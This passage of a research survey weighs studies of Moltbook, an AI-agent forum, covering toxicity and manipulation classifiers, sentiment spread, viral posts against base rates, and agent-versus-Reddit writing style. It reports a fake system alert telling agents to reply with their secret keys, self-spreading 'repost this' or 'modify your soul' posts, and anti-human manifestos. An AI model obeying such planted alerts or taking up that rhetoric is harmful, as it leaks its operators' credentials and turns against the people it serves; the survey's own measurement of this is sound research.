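The hardest results to reconcile concern whether submolts are becoming more alike. Li and colleagues find them growing apart, while Di Ciocco and colleagues find them growing closer. Their samples differ, since Li and colleagues chose 42 submolts with regular discussion and Di Ciocco and colleagues included any with at least 50 posts. Di Ciocco and colleagues also find most of the change towards the end of July, well after Li and colleagues' data ends. And communities can use increasingly different words while the overall meaning of their titles becomes more alike. Both trends could therefore be real, but nobody has yet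 applied both measures to the same submolts and weeks with equal amounts of text.

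## Sentiment, hostility and toxicity

Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 27.6 percent of their labelled messages as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these involve manipulation or fraud. The agents seem fairly polite, since the team found insults, harassment or hate in only 3.1 percent of labelled messages. Both figures may be far too high, because nobody has measured how often the classifier is wrong.

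### What the tools measure

A text has negative sentiment if it expresses something unfavourable, so a bug report can be negative without being unkind to anyone. An insult is an attack on somebody. Manipulative text is meant to steer the reader, often through warm language. Malicious intent depends on the writer's goal, so a fake system alert that asks agents for their passwords is malicious however politely it is worded. A sentiment classifier may well rate a friendly scam as positive and an honest complaint as negative.

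Standard toxicity tools mostly detect insults. Perspective, a scoring service often used on human forums, defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, according to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026). *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) uses six Perspective scores, none designed to detect scams: toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, identity attack, insult and threat. The same paper cautions that the scores signal potentially harmful language but do not establish the author's intent.

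Perspective's definition of toxicity depends on how people react, and the equivalent for agents is unclear. An agent returns to Moltbook because its heartbeat prompts it to, however rude the last reply was. A classifier trained on human text estimates how rude a message would seem on a human forum. This helps compare the wording of agents and people, but gives little information about how a message affects other agents. The classifier could also misclassify ordinary technical phrases such as "kill the process".

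### The five levels

Jiang and colleagues designed a scale that covers manipulation and malicious intent as well as insult. Zerhoudi and colleagues later applied it to 2,494,810 posts and comments, the same filtered subset they used to analyze topics.

| Level | What it covers | Jiang and colleagues, posts to Jan 31 | Zerhoudi and colleagues, posts and comments to Mar 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Normal discussion | 73.0% | 39.2% |
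| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration or mild provocation | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech or demeaning language | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | Love-bombing, appeals to fear, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks or instructions for abuse | 1.4% | 7.2% |

Jiang and colleagues give an example of each level. In the edgy post, a newcomer announces that it is "here to dominate". The toxic one profanely attacks an account called KingMolt for begging for upvotes. The manipulative one invites agents to join the Church of MEOWL and promises that its token holders "shall be spared" when Skynet rises. The malicious one imitates a system alert and orders agents to reply with their secret keys. The church is probably at least partly a joke, so a labeller has to guess how seriously to take it.

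Zerhoudi and colleagues place 688,418 messages in the last three levels. Of these, 63 percent are manipulative, 26 percent malicious and only 11 percent toxic, so the 27.6 percent figure mainly reflects manipulative messages.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure also happens to be close to the one from Jiang and colleagues, who report that about 27 percent of posts carry some risk, but only the latter includes edgy posts. Excluding those posts lowers Jiang and colleagues' rate to 18.6 percent, and including them raises Zerhoudi and colleagues' rate to 60.8 percent.

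### How far the teams checked the labels

Jiang and colleagues' two human annotators found toxicity harder to judge than topic. When they independently labelled the first 100 posts, their Cohen's kappa for toxicity was only 0.44. They then discussed the unclear cases, rewrote the guidelines and labelled the same posts again, which raised kappa to 0.75. On the rest of the 381 posts, it was 0.71.

The paper reports a single accuracy figure of 91.86 percent for GPT-5.2, which labelled the full corpus, and does not specify whether it refers to topic, toxicity or both. For comparison, a program that labelled every post safe would get toxicity right about 73 percent of the time. The sample should contain only about five malicious posts, too few to test accuracy at that level.

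Zerhoudi and colleagues extended these labels to their own data with the nearest-cluster method they used for topics, again with 20 clusters per label. They mention a validation of the original 44,376 labels with GPT-5.1, but report no test of their own results against held-out human labels.

The method can undercount or overcount small classes. It may have missed political posts, and it could overcount the malicious level because the 633 malicious posts have as many clusters as the 32,399 safe ones. Like a keyword rule, it can also confuse a warning about wallet theft with an attempt at it. These last two problems could help explain why the malicious share is five times as high as in Jiang and colleagues' data.

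The toxic share, however, fell from 10.4 to 3.1 percent. The launch-week floods may have inflated the earlier figure. The share of posts that Jiang and colleagues classified as harmful peaked at 66.7 percent in one hour of January 31, the day of the Hackerclaw flood. They do not report which level they assigned to the flood's 4,535 posts. The repeated slogan, about trading karma, seems to fit "manipulative" best, but that level has only 2,977 posts, so at least a third of the copies must be in other levels. If many of them were labeled toxic, genuine insults made up much less than 10 percent of posts even in the first days.

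### Correcting for classifier errors

Suppose a classifier catches a share s of the harmful messages and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true harmful share is p, the share it flags is

r = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (r − f) / (s − f).

If the classifier caught 90 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 20 percent of harmless ones, an observed rate of 27.6 percent would mean a true rate of (27.6 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 11 percent. In a sample of 1,000 messages, 109 would be harmful. The classifier would flag 98 of these and 178 harmless ones, for a total of 276. If it wrongly flagged only 10 percent of harmless messages, the true rate would be 22 percent.

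Small classifier errors matter even more when the class is rare. If the classifier catches 80 percent of toxic messages and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others, the observed rate of 3.1 percent implies a true rate of (3.1 − 3) / (80 − 3), or about 0.1 percent. About 29 of every 30 flagged messages would then be mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, the true rate would be about 2.7 percent. The published figure is therefore compatible with almost no toxic messages or with about one in forty.

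These error rates are assumptions, but real ones can be worse. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested Perspective on human-labelled Reddit text from communities devoted to otome games, a genre of romance game. Perspective labelled 93 percent of the texts correctly, but it caught only 39 percent of the toxic ones, and only 25 percent of the texts it flagged were toxic. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the non-toxic texts. At that rate, it would flag about 5 percent of messages on a forum with no toxic messages, which is higher than the toxicity rate reported for Moltbook.

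### Differences between subjects

The labels vary greatly by topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues report the following shares within each topic:

| Topic | Safe | Edgy | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 16.8% | 41.9% | 3.0% | 38.3% | 0.1% |
| Technology | 66.9% | 13.5% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Socializing | 68.3% | 20.1% | 0.3% | 10.9% | 0.5% |
| Economics | 37.9% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 48.5% |
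| Viewpoint | 10.0% | 70.4% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 0.3% |
| Promotion | 37.7% | 27.2% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 19.2% |
| Politics | 0.2% | 50.8% | 35.6% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| Spam | 65.0% | 27.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Politics has by far the highest share of insults, but the category is so small that it contains only about 2,700 toxic messages. Viewpoint, with a rate of 5.4 percent, contains about 29,000.

Jiang and colleagues also find economics the most malicious topic and politics the most insulting, but their percentages are very different. They label 6.3 percent of economics posts malicious, against 48.5 percent here, and 39.7 percent of political posts safe, against 0.2 percent here (about 17 of 7,642 messages). Crypto scams may have become more common after January, which could explain some of the gap in economics. But with so few political messages labelled safe, the labels here more likely reflect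 a message's subject than its tone.

The shares by topic are also inconsistent with the totals. They imply about 236,000 malicious messages in economics, promotion and technology alone, but the whole dataset has 179,136. Jiang and colleagues' results have a smaller mismatch. Their shares for socializing and viewpoint imply about 3,170 manipulative posts, but the stated total is 2,977. The ranking of topics is safer to use than the exact percentages.

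Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared each comment's level with that of the post above it. Only 29.8 percent of toxic comments were under toxic posts, while 61.0 percent of safe comments were under safe posts. The team concludes that commenters often bring hostility into harmless threads. But safe posts are common and toxic ones rare, so these percentages should be compared with what chance would produce. If the posts that receive comments have roughly the same mix of levels as the whole dataset, a toxic comment is nearly ten times as likely as a random comment to be under a toxic post, while a safe comment is only 1.6 times as likely as a random one to be under a safe post. Toxic comments are therefore strongly concentrated under toxic posts, even though most appear elsewhere.

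### Ten accounts

Ten of the 30,528 authors in the dataset wrote 141,258 of the toxic, manipulative and malicious messages, or 20.5 percent. Much of this is because they posted so often. Dividing each account's harmful messages by its harmful share gives about 276,000 messages for the ten, or 11 percent of the dataset, and about half of those count as harmful. Without these accounts, the overall harmful share would fall from 27.6 percent to about 24.7 percent, so they do not explain the high overall rate.

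Six of the ten look much alike. For each, 63 to 66 percent of messages are harmful and 30 to 32 percent are edgy, and their comments match the post's topic at similarly low rates. One operator may have run all six, or several operators may have used the same setup. Together they wrote 13 percent of all harmful messages.

The account with the largest number of harmful messages (22,447) mainly repeats itself. Its comments have an average similarity of 0.93 to one another, so if the classifier misjudged one template, it probably made the same mistake thousands of times. Counting distinct texts would show how many of the harmful messages are repeats, but the paper reports only totals.

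The ten accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as evidence that votes do not penalise harmful behaviour. One account, with a harmful share of 99.1 percent, received 165 of the downvotes.

### Sentiment and emotion

Studies of sentiment find mostly neutral text. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li and colleagues ran two pretrained classifiers on 106,136 English posts from the first days. The first labelled 64.7 percent of posts neutral, 25.4 percent positive and 9.9 percent negative. The second, which sorted posts into six basic emotions or neutral, labelled 79.9 percent neutral, 15.9 percent happy, 1.9 percent fearful, 1.6 percent angry, 0.4 percent surprised, 0.3 percent disgusted and 0.2 percent sad.

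Most happy posts are greetings or offers of help. Happiness appears in 44 percent of posts about community life and 46 percent of those about assisting humans. Only 6 percent of posts about consciousness and identity express happiness, and 0.2 percent express sadness, even though many describe losing all memory between sessions. Negative sentiment is most common in posts about security threats and code, at about 12 percent each, probably because these posts discuss attacks and failures.

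Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, analysed 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments from the Observatory Archive, up to May 6. They tested four classifiers on 300 hand-labelled Moltbook messages and chose the most accurate, which was right 84 percent of the time. The others were right 62, 56 and 39 percent of the time, so sentiment figures can depend heavily on the choice of model. The chosen classifier labelled 79.8 percent of posts neutral, 12.2 percent positive and 8.0 percent negative. The neutral share was higher than in the first days, as one would expect once minting posts were common. Comments were more emotional, with 26.6 percent positive and 19.6 percent negative.

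Negative posts received 1.54 archived comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. Minting posts may account for much of that gap. If the 1.38 million token posts Ayan counted were all in this dataset, neutral and without comments, the remaining neutral posts would average 1.06 comments, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. Minting less easily explains why positive posts averaged only 0.38 comments.

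### Whether negative sentiment spreads

The team mainly wanted to know whether negativity spreads through replies. They linked each comment to the message it answered, then repeated the analysis with the replies' sentiment labels randomly shuffled.

| Message answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
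| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, replies shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

Most replies to negative messages are neutral, which Ben Chaabane and colleagues take as evidence that agents neutralise negativity. The shuffled data do not support this, because neutral replies are just as common when messages and replies are paired at random. Sentiment carries over from message to reply, and positive sentiment does so more strongly than negative. A reply is ten percentage points more likely to be negative, and ten points less likely to be positive, when it answers a negative message. The topic of the message may produce some of this effect, since a reply to a post about a security breach will tend to use negative words too.

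Some of the negative replies also come from very active accounts. When the team removed the most active tenth of agents, the negative share of replies to negative messages fell from 29.7 to 23.5 percent. They found no sign that negative sentiment on one day made the next day more negative, as the sentiment of posts predicted the sentiment of the next day's comments no better than that of the same day's comments. The study did not apply the same classifier to human threads, so it cannot establish that agents spread negativity less than people do.

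### Comparison with human threads

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, November 2026) does apply the same tools to both. The team took 120 Reddit threads written before ChatGPT and had GPT-5.2 continue each with 15 comments, in one version without a persona and in another as users with writing styles drawn from real Reddit accounts. They also collected 12,701 comments from 485 Moltbook threads. They measured sentiment with VADER, a word-based score from −1 to 1, and toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier that scores each comment from 0 to 1.

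| Threads | Mean sentiment | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Human Reddit comments | 0.14 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5.2 without personas | 0.29 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 with personas | 0.22 | 0.035 |
| Moltbook | 0.34 | 0.013 |

A mean toxicity of 0.108 is an average score, not the share of comments that were toxic. The GPT-5.2 comments are the best evidence because they continue the same threads as the human ones, which holds the subject constant. The model's average toxicity was still about a third of the human level or less. When the model without personas entered a thread after 25 human comments instead of none, its toxicity score rose by only 0.012, compared with a gap of 0.080 between its score and that of the human comments. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran live discussions about Thanksgiving with 221 students, some of whom had AI agents in their group, but they report no toxicity scores for these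 discussions.

The Moltbook threads are harder to compare because their subjects differ from those on Reddit. The team matched them only by broad area, and "entertainment" on Moltbook includes philosophy and general musings. Even so, Moltbook had the lowest toxicity in all four areas. Low toxicity doesn't rule out a large amount of manipulation and fraud, since Detoxify would give a politely worded scam a low score.

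## How the viral posts compare with the ordinary ones

In Moltbook's first week, people on other social networks shared screenshots of agents founding a religion, threatening humanity, proposing private languages and reflecting on their own consciousness. The first three subjects each make up roughly 1 percent or less of the forum's posts. Agents reflect on their own nature much more often, in around 10 percent of posts excluding spam.

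### Where the famous posts came from

The religion was Crustafarianism. Li dates its founding post, which offered 63 seats for prophets, to January 29. The owner of the agent behind it claims that the agent set up the community "while I slept", according to *Best Of Moltbook*, an early selection of Moltbook posts that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In a follow-up post, *Moltbook*, Alexander doubts this and suspects human guidance or a standing instruction to keep working on the religion. The community stayed small, and *Agents in the Wild* counts 153 posts and 51 subscribers by February 5.

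An agent called evil posted the best-known manifesto, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which calls humans a failure and agents "the new gods". *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) recorded a score of 65,306 for it on January 31. *Agents in the Wild*, which uses a later version of the same archive, gives 190. Other posts of this kind were easy to stage. The Daily Dot reports that one X user posted screenshots of how they had directed their bot to announce a plan to "overthrow humanity".

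Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots about private communication. According to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, two led to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Reason (2026) adds that one of the marketers owned the bot that had suggested an agents-only language.

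The origin of the reflections on consciousness is less doubtful. Alexander's selection includes a post by an agent called Pith about what changed when it began running on a different model. He also had his own agent join the forum, and it wrote comments much like the others. This shows that an agent can produce such text without a human dictating it, but not how often that happens.

### How posts were selected

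Operators were the first to select for dramatic posts, through the prompts they gave their agents. Alexander searched for prompts that operators had made public and found four, most of them variants of "go viral" or "be crazy". Four prompts are weak evidence about the tens of thousands of other agents, but an agent with such a prompt will write more dramatic posts than one told to share what it has learned.

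The most upvoted posts on the forum were at first undramatic. When Alexander made his selection, the top post was an account of a routine coding task, which other agents called "Brilliant" and "solid work". The second was a complaint in Chinese about context compression, the shortening of an agent's earlier conversation to fit its memory limit. Its author had registered a second account after forgetting the first.

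The ranking by upvotes soon became useless. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, which Alexander attributes to an exploit by an owner promoting a crypto token. altsoph noticed posts with hundreds of thousands of upvotes in m/general, a submolt that had 6,085 subscribers.

The four highest-scoring posts in *Agents in the Wild* are one titled "NUCLEAR WAR" and three that urge agents to free themselves. Those three posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, three of the four accounts in the bot farm that Li found flooding the comments. The scores of those posts are therefore very weak evidence that agents preferred such posts.

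People also chose which posts to share. Alexander says he picked his favourites, and warns that any particularly interesting post might have been a human's idea.

### What a set of screenshots can show

Suppose people share screenshots of 50 striking posts from a forum with a million posts. If the screenshots are genuine, at least 0.005 percent of the forum's posts are striking. The true share could also be 1 percent or 30 percent, because people may not have shared every striking post. Screenshots of another 50 striking posts would raise the minimum to 0.01 percent but would not lower the maximum.

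Selection also changes the mix of posts that people see. If a share p of all posts is dramatic, and a dramatic post is k times as likely to be shared as any other, then the dramatic share of the shared posts is

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If 1 percent of 10,000 posts are dramatic and people share one in a hundred of the 9,900 ordinary posts, they share 99 ordinary posts. If they are 20 times as likely to share a dramatic post, they also share 20 of the 100 dramatic ones. Outsiders then see 119 posts, of which 17 percent are dramatic. For half of the shared posts to be dramatic, people would have to be 99 times as likely to share a dramatic post as an ordinary one.

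### The measured shares

| Subject | Source and text examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | *Agents in the Wild*, posts in the Crustafarianism submolt, to Feb 5 | 0.11% |
| Religion | Li, Crustafarianism keywords, before and after the outage | 0.51%, then 0.18% |
| Religion | 10a Labs, cluster on AI churches, posts with over 50 comments | 0.77% |
| Hostility to humans | *Agents in the Wild*, keywords in posts | 0.47% |
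| Hostility to humans | Li, keywords, before and after the outage | 0.43%, then 0.06% |
| Secret languages | Li, keywords, before and after the outage | 0.75%, then 0.48% |
| Consciousness | Li, keywords, before and after the outage | 10.2%, then 4.0% |
| Consciousness and agency | *Agents in the Wild*, keywords in posts | 12.9% |
| Consciousness and identity | Li and colleagues, clusters of English titles, to Feb 4 | 30.9% |
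| Identity | Holtz, keywords in unduplicated posts and comments, to Jan 31 | 68.1% |

*Agents in the Wild* also reports 19,988 mentions of religion in posts and comments. These appear in at most 4.1 percent of messages, since one message can contain several mentions. The count may also include mentions that aren't about agents' own religions, such as those by an agent that reminds its owner to pray.

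The same paper classes 9.92 percent of posts as pro-human, 21 times as many as it classes as anti-human, and describes the anti-human posts as often satirical. Part of the gap comes from Moltbook's instructions to agents. The skill file included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today" but no suggestion to write manifestos.

The anti-human share also depends heavily on whether one spammer's posts are counted, because the Hackerclaw slogan includes the words "No more humans". *Agents in the Wild* found only 646 anti-human posts in total, so it must have missed nearly all of the 5,295 copies of the slogan or not counted them as anti-human. Adding them all would raise the share from 0.47 percent to about 4 percent.

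Riegler and Gautam examined 19,802 posts from January 28 to 31, nearly half of those on the forum at the time. They class 350 (1.8 percent) as ideological, which includes both Crustafarianism and discussions of AI consciousness. Their overall rating is "critical", and they highlight the manifestos in their summary, but they give a count of only "7+" for the category that covers manifestos and offensive usernames. The rating reflects how severe they considered the content, not how common it was. They acknowledge that vote manipulation could explain the manifestos' scores.

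### How broad word lists inflate a share

Holtz's 68.1 percent comes from the fifteen-word identity list that includes "think" and "feel". A long list of common words will match most text, whatever the subject. If each of the fifteen words appeared independently in 5 percent of messages, about 54 percent of messages (1 − 0.95¹⁵) would contain at least one.

The word "consciousness" appears in about 6.2 percent of the messages in Holtz's dataset. That count includes duplicates, so it is not directly comparable with the 68.1 percent, but the difference is far too large for duplicates to explain. Some of the messages without the word discuss identity in other terms, but many probably don't discuss it at all.

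*Agents in the Wild* shows the same effect within a single dataset. 12.9 percent of posts match its category for consciousness and agency, while 29.2 percent match a separate list of identity terms such as "consciousness" and "autonomy".

The paper finds that 28.7 percent of posts touch on safety-related themes, a figure that combines six categories, including security, ethics and consciousness. The categories overlap, so their shares add up to 55.7 percent. Without consciousness and agency, the total would be between 15.8 and 28.7 percent. "Consciousness" is mentioned 38,838 times in posts and comments and "autonomy" 31,893 times, compared with 1,676 for prompt injection and 447 for jailbreaks. The same measure classifies 74 percent of the content in m/sport as safety-related, which suggests that the word lists match a lot of unrelated text. The 28.7 percent is better read as the share of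 posts that use certain words than as the share that are dangerous or discuss danger.

### Two meanings of "ordinary"

People who objected to the screenshots often said that ordinary posts were duller. "Duller" could mean spam or practical talk, which would give very different pictures of the forum.

Ayan found that 62.8 percent of posts were token posts, so the ordinary post is a token post if "ordinary" means most common. Because token posts take up so much of the total, a subject that makes up 10 percent of the other posts makes up only 3.7 percent of all posts.

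Practical talk is common once the spam is removed. Li and colleagues assign 22.0 percent of English titles to building and debugging software, and 5.4 percent to helping humans. 10a Labs clustered 4,943 heavily discussed posts, and the largest group, with 294 posts, is about managing an agent's memory. The groups on AI churches, consciousness (two groups) and human extinction contain 110 posts in total.

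The agents' upvotes in that sample don't clearly favour either kind. Posts in the larger consciousness group averaged 101 upvotes and those about memory management averaged 27, but the 17 posts about agents working overnight averaged 233. With groups this small, one popular post can determine the average.

Practical posts can also be fiction. Alexander describes an agent that thanked another for a useful workflow and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, though agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks. Classifying a post as practical therefore identifies its topic but doesn't confirm that the work took place.

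### Whether the famous posts misled people

Posts about hostility to humans, religion and secret languages went viral but were rare. The New York Post ran the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall," but by narrow measures, each of these subjects accounts for fewer than one post in a hundred. If 0.47 percent of posts are anti-human, people would have to be about 210 times as likely to share an anti-human post as any other for such posts to make up half of what they shared. None of these studies measured how often people shared each kind, so the actual factor is unknown.

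The religions and manifestos might still have mattered if they had spread from agent to agent, but *Mind Viruses* (2026), which looked for this in posts up to March 18, gives no evidence of a movement. The team first removed every post that mentioned the minting convention MBC-20, which cut the dataset from 1.4 million to 0.7 million posts. They then searched for phrases such as "repost this" and "modify your soul", and found about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors, or 0.3 percent of the remaining posts. Some groups of similar posts looked like an idea spreading, but one agent or a few had written nearly all the posts in each group, and the posts stopped soon after those agents stopped writing them. The search would miss an idea that spread without any of the chosen phrases.

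Posts about consciousness, by contrast, were common. Even the narrower word lists match 10 to 13 percent of posts from the early period, and consciousness is the largest theme in Li and colleagues' clusters. If 12.9 percent of posts were about it, people would need to be only about seven times as likely to share one of them as any other post for the topic to make up half of what they shared. The screenshots may well have exaggerated how much agents wrote about their own nature.

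The 30.9 percent figure is probably too high, because it depends on how two researchers labelled clusters of titles. Counting by community gives under 1 percent of the forum, since Ayan finds fewer than 18,000 posts each in m/philosophy and m/consciousness. That is much too low, because by Li and colleagues' figures, nearly three-quarters of the posts on this theme are in m/general.

The skill file also suggested that agents start a discussion about "AI/agent life", although Li finds that only 1.4 percent of posts closely match that suggestion. By February 6 the genre was familiar enough for an agent to mock "every consciousness spiral" and every manifesto, in a post that *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces.

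Li draws the opposite conclusion from the outage that began on January 31. The share of posts with consciousness keywords fell from 10.2 to 4.0 percent afterwards, which he takes as a sign that human effort had kept the subject going. Spam is a simpler explanation, because the share stayed close to 10 percent when Chen and colleagues excluded it. Spam alone would explain Li's drop if it made up about 60 percent of posts after the restart, which is plausible given how much minting there was then.

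Spam cannot explain the whole decline in hostility. Li finds that the share of anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent. If it had fallen only as much as the share of consciousness posts, it would have been 0.17 percent. The manifestos largely disappeared after the first week, while agents kept writing about their own nature.

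## How agent text differs from human social media text

Agents on Moltbook have measurable writing habits that distinguish their text from that of Reddit users. A classifier built by Goyal and colleagues told the two apart 95.2 percent of the time. Most of the individual differences are small or moderate, and some reflect code, links and foreign-language text more than style. It is also unclear how much the differences come from the language models and how much from their instructions and templates.

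### How the differences are measured

The main tool is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that sorts English words into categories such as anger or insight. A text's score for a category is the percentage of its words in that category. "I was so angry at my boss" has seven words, so it scores 14 percent for anger and 29 percent for the first person singular ("I" and "my").

Percentage differences between two groups can mislead when a category is rare. Moltbook posts contain 77 percent fewer anger words than Reddit posts, but that means about half a word per post instead of two. Goyal and colleagues therefore also report an effect size, Cohen's d:

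d = (M − R) / s,

where M and R are the mean scores on Moltbook and Reddit, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual texts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve and d is −1, a random Reddit post scores higher than a random Moltbook post about 76 percent of the time. If d is −0.3, it does so 58 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

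### Word categories on Moltbook and Reddit

Goyal and colleagues applied LIWC to the five pairs of communities with matching names that they also used to compare vocabularies. The 9,530 Moltbook posts and 10,680 Reddit posts date from the same two weeks.

| Category, posts only | Moltbook | Reddit | Difference | d | Difference relative to function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words ("the", "of", "because") | 30.9% | 41.9% | −26% | −0.75 | – |
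| "I" and related words | 1.8% | 6.6% | −72% | −1.01 | −62% |
| "We" and related words | 1.0% | 0.5% | +111% | +0.33 | +185% |
| Positive emotion | 3.2% | 4.6% | −31% | −0.38 | −7% |
| Negative emotion | 1.0% | 2.9% | −64% | −0.53 | −51% |
| Anger | 0.2% | 0.9% | −77% | −0.31 | −69% |
| Social words | 5.6% | 8.1% | −31% | −0.43 | −7% |
| Focus on the past | 1.2% | 3.2% | −63% | −0.72 | −50% |
| Insight ("think", "know") | 3.3% | 2.6% | +27% | +0.19 | +72% |

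Of the 33 categories the team reports for posts, 13 have an effect size below 0.2, 12 are between 0.2 and 0.5, and 8 are above 0.5, with only "I" above 0.8. In comments, the gap in "I" shrinks to −0.35 and the gap in function words grows to −0.99.

The "I" gap in posts may partly reflect which communities the posts came from. On Reddit, the rate of "I" is 6.6 percent in posts but 2.5 percent in comments, which suggests that many of the posts are confessions from r/offmychest. The table pools all five communities, and the paper does not include post counts for each. If r/offmychest supplied a larger share of the Reddit posts than its namesake did of the Moltbook posts, the pooled figures make agents look more impersonal than they are.

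The differences remained when the team gave every author equal weight, so a few very active accounts do not explain them. The gap in the use of "I" in posts widened to −1.19, and the gap in function words in comments narrowed only to −0.74.

Tentative words are 9 percent less common in Moltbook posts, and words expressing certainty are 10 percent less common. In comments, both are about a third less common. Agents seem to say less often how sure or unsure they are, which gives little support to the paper's abstract, where they are described as shifted "toward assertion over exploration".

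### Code, links and other languages

LIWC recognises only English words, so code, links and foreign-language text lower a post's score in every category. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which applies LIWC to records of agents at work, first removes code, links and file paths, then drops any text with fewer than 50 words of prose left. Goyal and colleagues dropped only empty texts and describe no language filter. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* reports that only 80.1 percent of posts and 85.6 percent of comments in the 100 largest submolts are in English. The English share may be higher in the five matched communities. But if a fifth of the posts scored zero in every category, every average would be a fifth lower, even if agents wrote English exactly as Reddit users do.

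The last column of the table gives a rough correction by comparing each category with the function words in the same text. After this correction, social words and positive emotion nearly match Reddit, while "I", anger and words about the past remain much rarer. This overcorrects if agents use fewer function words than humans, which they probably do to some extent. Articles such as "the" are 32 percent more common in Moltbook posts, even though code and foreign text would make them rarer, which suggests a more formal style with more nouns and fewer pronouns and conjunctions.

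Readability scores have a similar weakness. The Coleman–Liau index estimates the school grade needed to understand a text as

0.0588L − 0.296S − 15.8,

where L is the number of letters and S the number of sentences per 100 words. Goyal and colleagues report an average of 16.1 for Moltbook posts, which is university level, and 7.5 for Reddit posts. But the average word length (5.0 letters) and sentence length (16.4 words) that they give for Moltbook would produce a grade of only about 12. The effect size is just 0.37 for a gap of nearly nine grades, which implies a standard deviation of about 23 grades. Ordinary prose does not vary that much, so the software probably counted links or text without spaces as extremely long words.

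*The Moltbook Files* reports a median Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8.7, a figure that a few posts with extreme scores would hardly affect. Agents use longer words than Reddit users, but most of their posts are not hard to read.

### Where the gap is widest

Agents and humans differ in word use about as much in m/technology as in m/offmychest, the community for personal confessions, when the difference is averaged over all categories. The average difference is slightly smaller in m/consciousness and m/philosophy. In m/technology, the difference comes mainly from complexity, while in m/offmychest it comes mainly from missing emotion and self-reference.

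The communities differ more in how the two groups use the same words. The team chose 15 concepts per community, such as "grief" and "family" for m/offmychest, and embedded passages containing each concept. They then averaged the embeddings for each platform and measured the cosine distance between the averages.

| Community | Distance between agents' and humans' usage |
|---|---|
| offmychest | 0.345 |
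| philosophy | 0.236 |
| technology | 0.169 |
| consciousness | 0.077 |
| trading | 0.076 |

The figure for philosophy depends heavily on a few accounts. Recalculating without the most active 1 percent of authors on each platform lowered it from 0.221 to 0.128, below the figure for technology. The figure for offmychest fell from 0.317 to 0.226 but was still the highest of the five communities. Offmychest is the only one devoted to emotional disclosure, so the result may not hold for emotional support in general.

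The distance between agent and human text about consciousness is surprisingly small, even though each group often writes about itself. Goyal and colleagues suggest that models closely reproduce the vocabulary of philosophy of mind because they were trained on so much of it.

### Telling single agents apart

Although agents as a group have a recognisable style, individual agents are easier to identify than individual people. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to decide which of 50 authors wrote a text. It was right 89.6 percent of the time on Moltbook and 45.8 percent on Reddit. Guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. With only ten texts per author, the figures fell to 80.0 and 30.4 percent. Given only eight measures of each text, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, the classifier was still right 48.6 percent of the time on Moltbook and 14.7 percent on Reddit.

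Repeated text may account for much of this. The team does not mention removing duplicates, and a classifier trained on one copy of a template will easily recognise another. The 50 authors were also the most active on each platform, and on Moltbook the most active accounts are the most likely to run on scripts.

The result may therefore not apply to ordinary agents. When the team mapped authors by style, most agents formed a tight cluster and a minority lay far outside it, while Reddit users were spread more evenly. This fits Lai and colleagues' finding that agents write more alike than Reddit users do. A typical agent could well be harder to identify than a typical person, even if the busiest 50 agents are easy to identify.

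### Vocabulary and set phrases

Within single posts, Goyal and colleagues find the same average type-token ratio (different words divided by all words) on Moltbook and Reddit, 0.73. Two studies conclude from word frequencies that Moltbook's language is unusually repetitive. *The Moltbook Files* counts 170,419 different words among the 23.2 million in its whole corpus, a ratio of 0.007, and calls this extremely low. But the ratio always falls as a corpus grows, because new text mostly reuses old words. A corpus this size would need 2.3 million different words to reach even 0.1.

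Holtz fitted Zipf's law to Moltbook text. Under this law, the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to 1/rˢ. In English the exponent s is usually about 1, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Holtz finds an exponent of 1.70 for Moltbook, at which the tenth word would appear about a fiftieth as often, and suggests that formulaic or templated writing is the reason.

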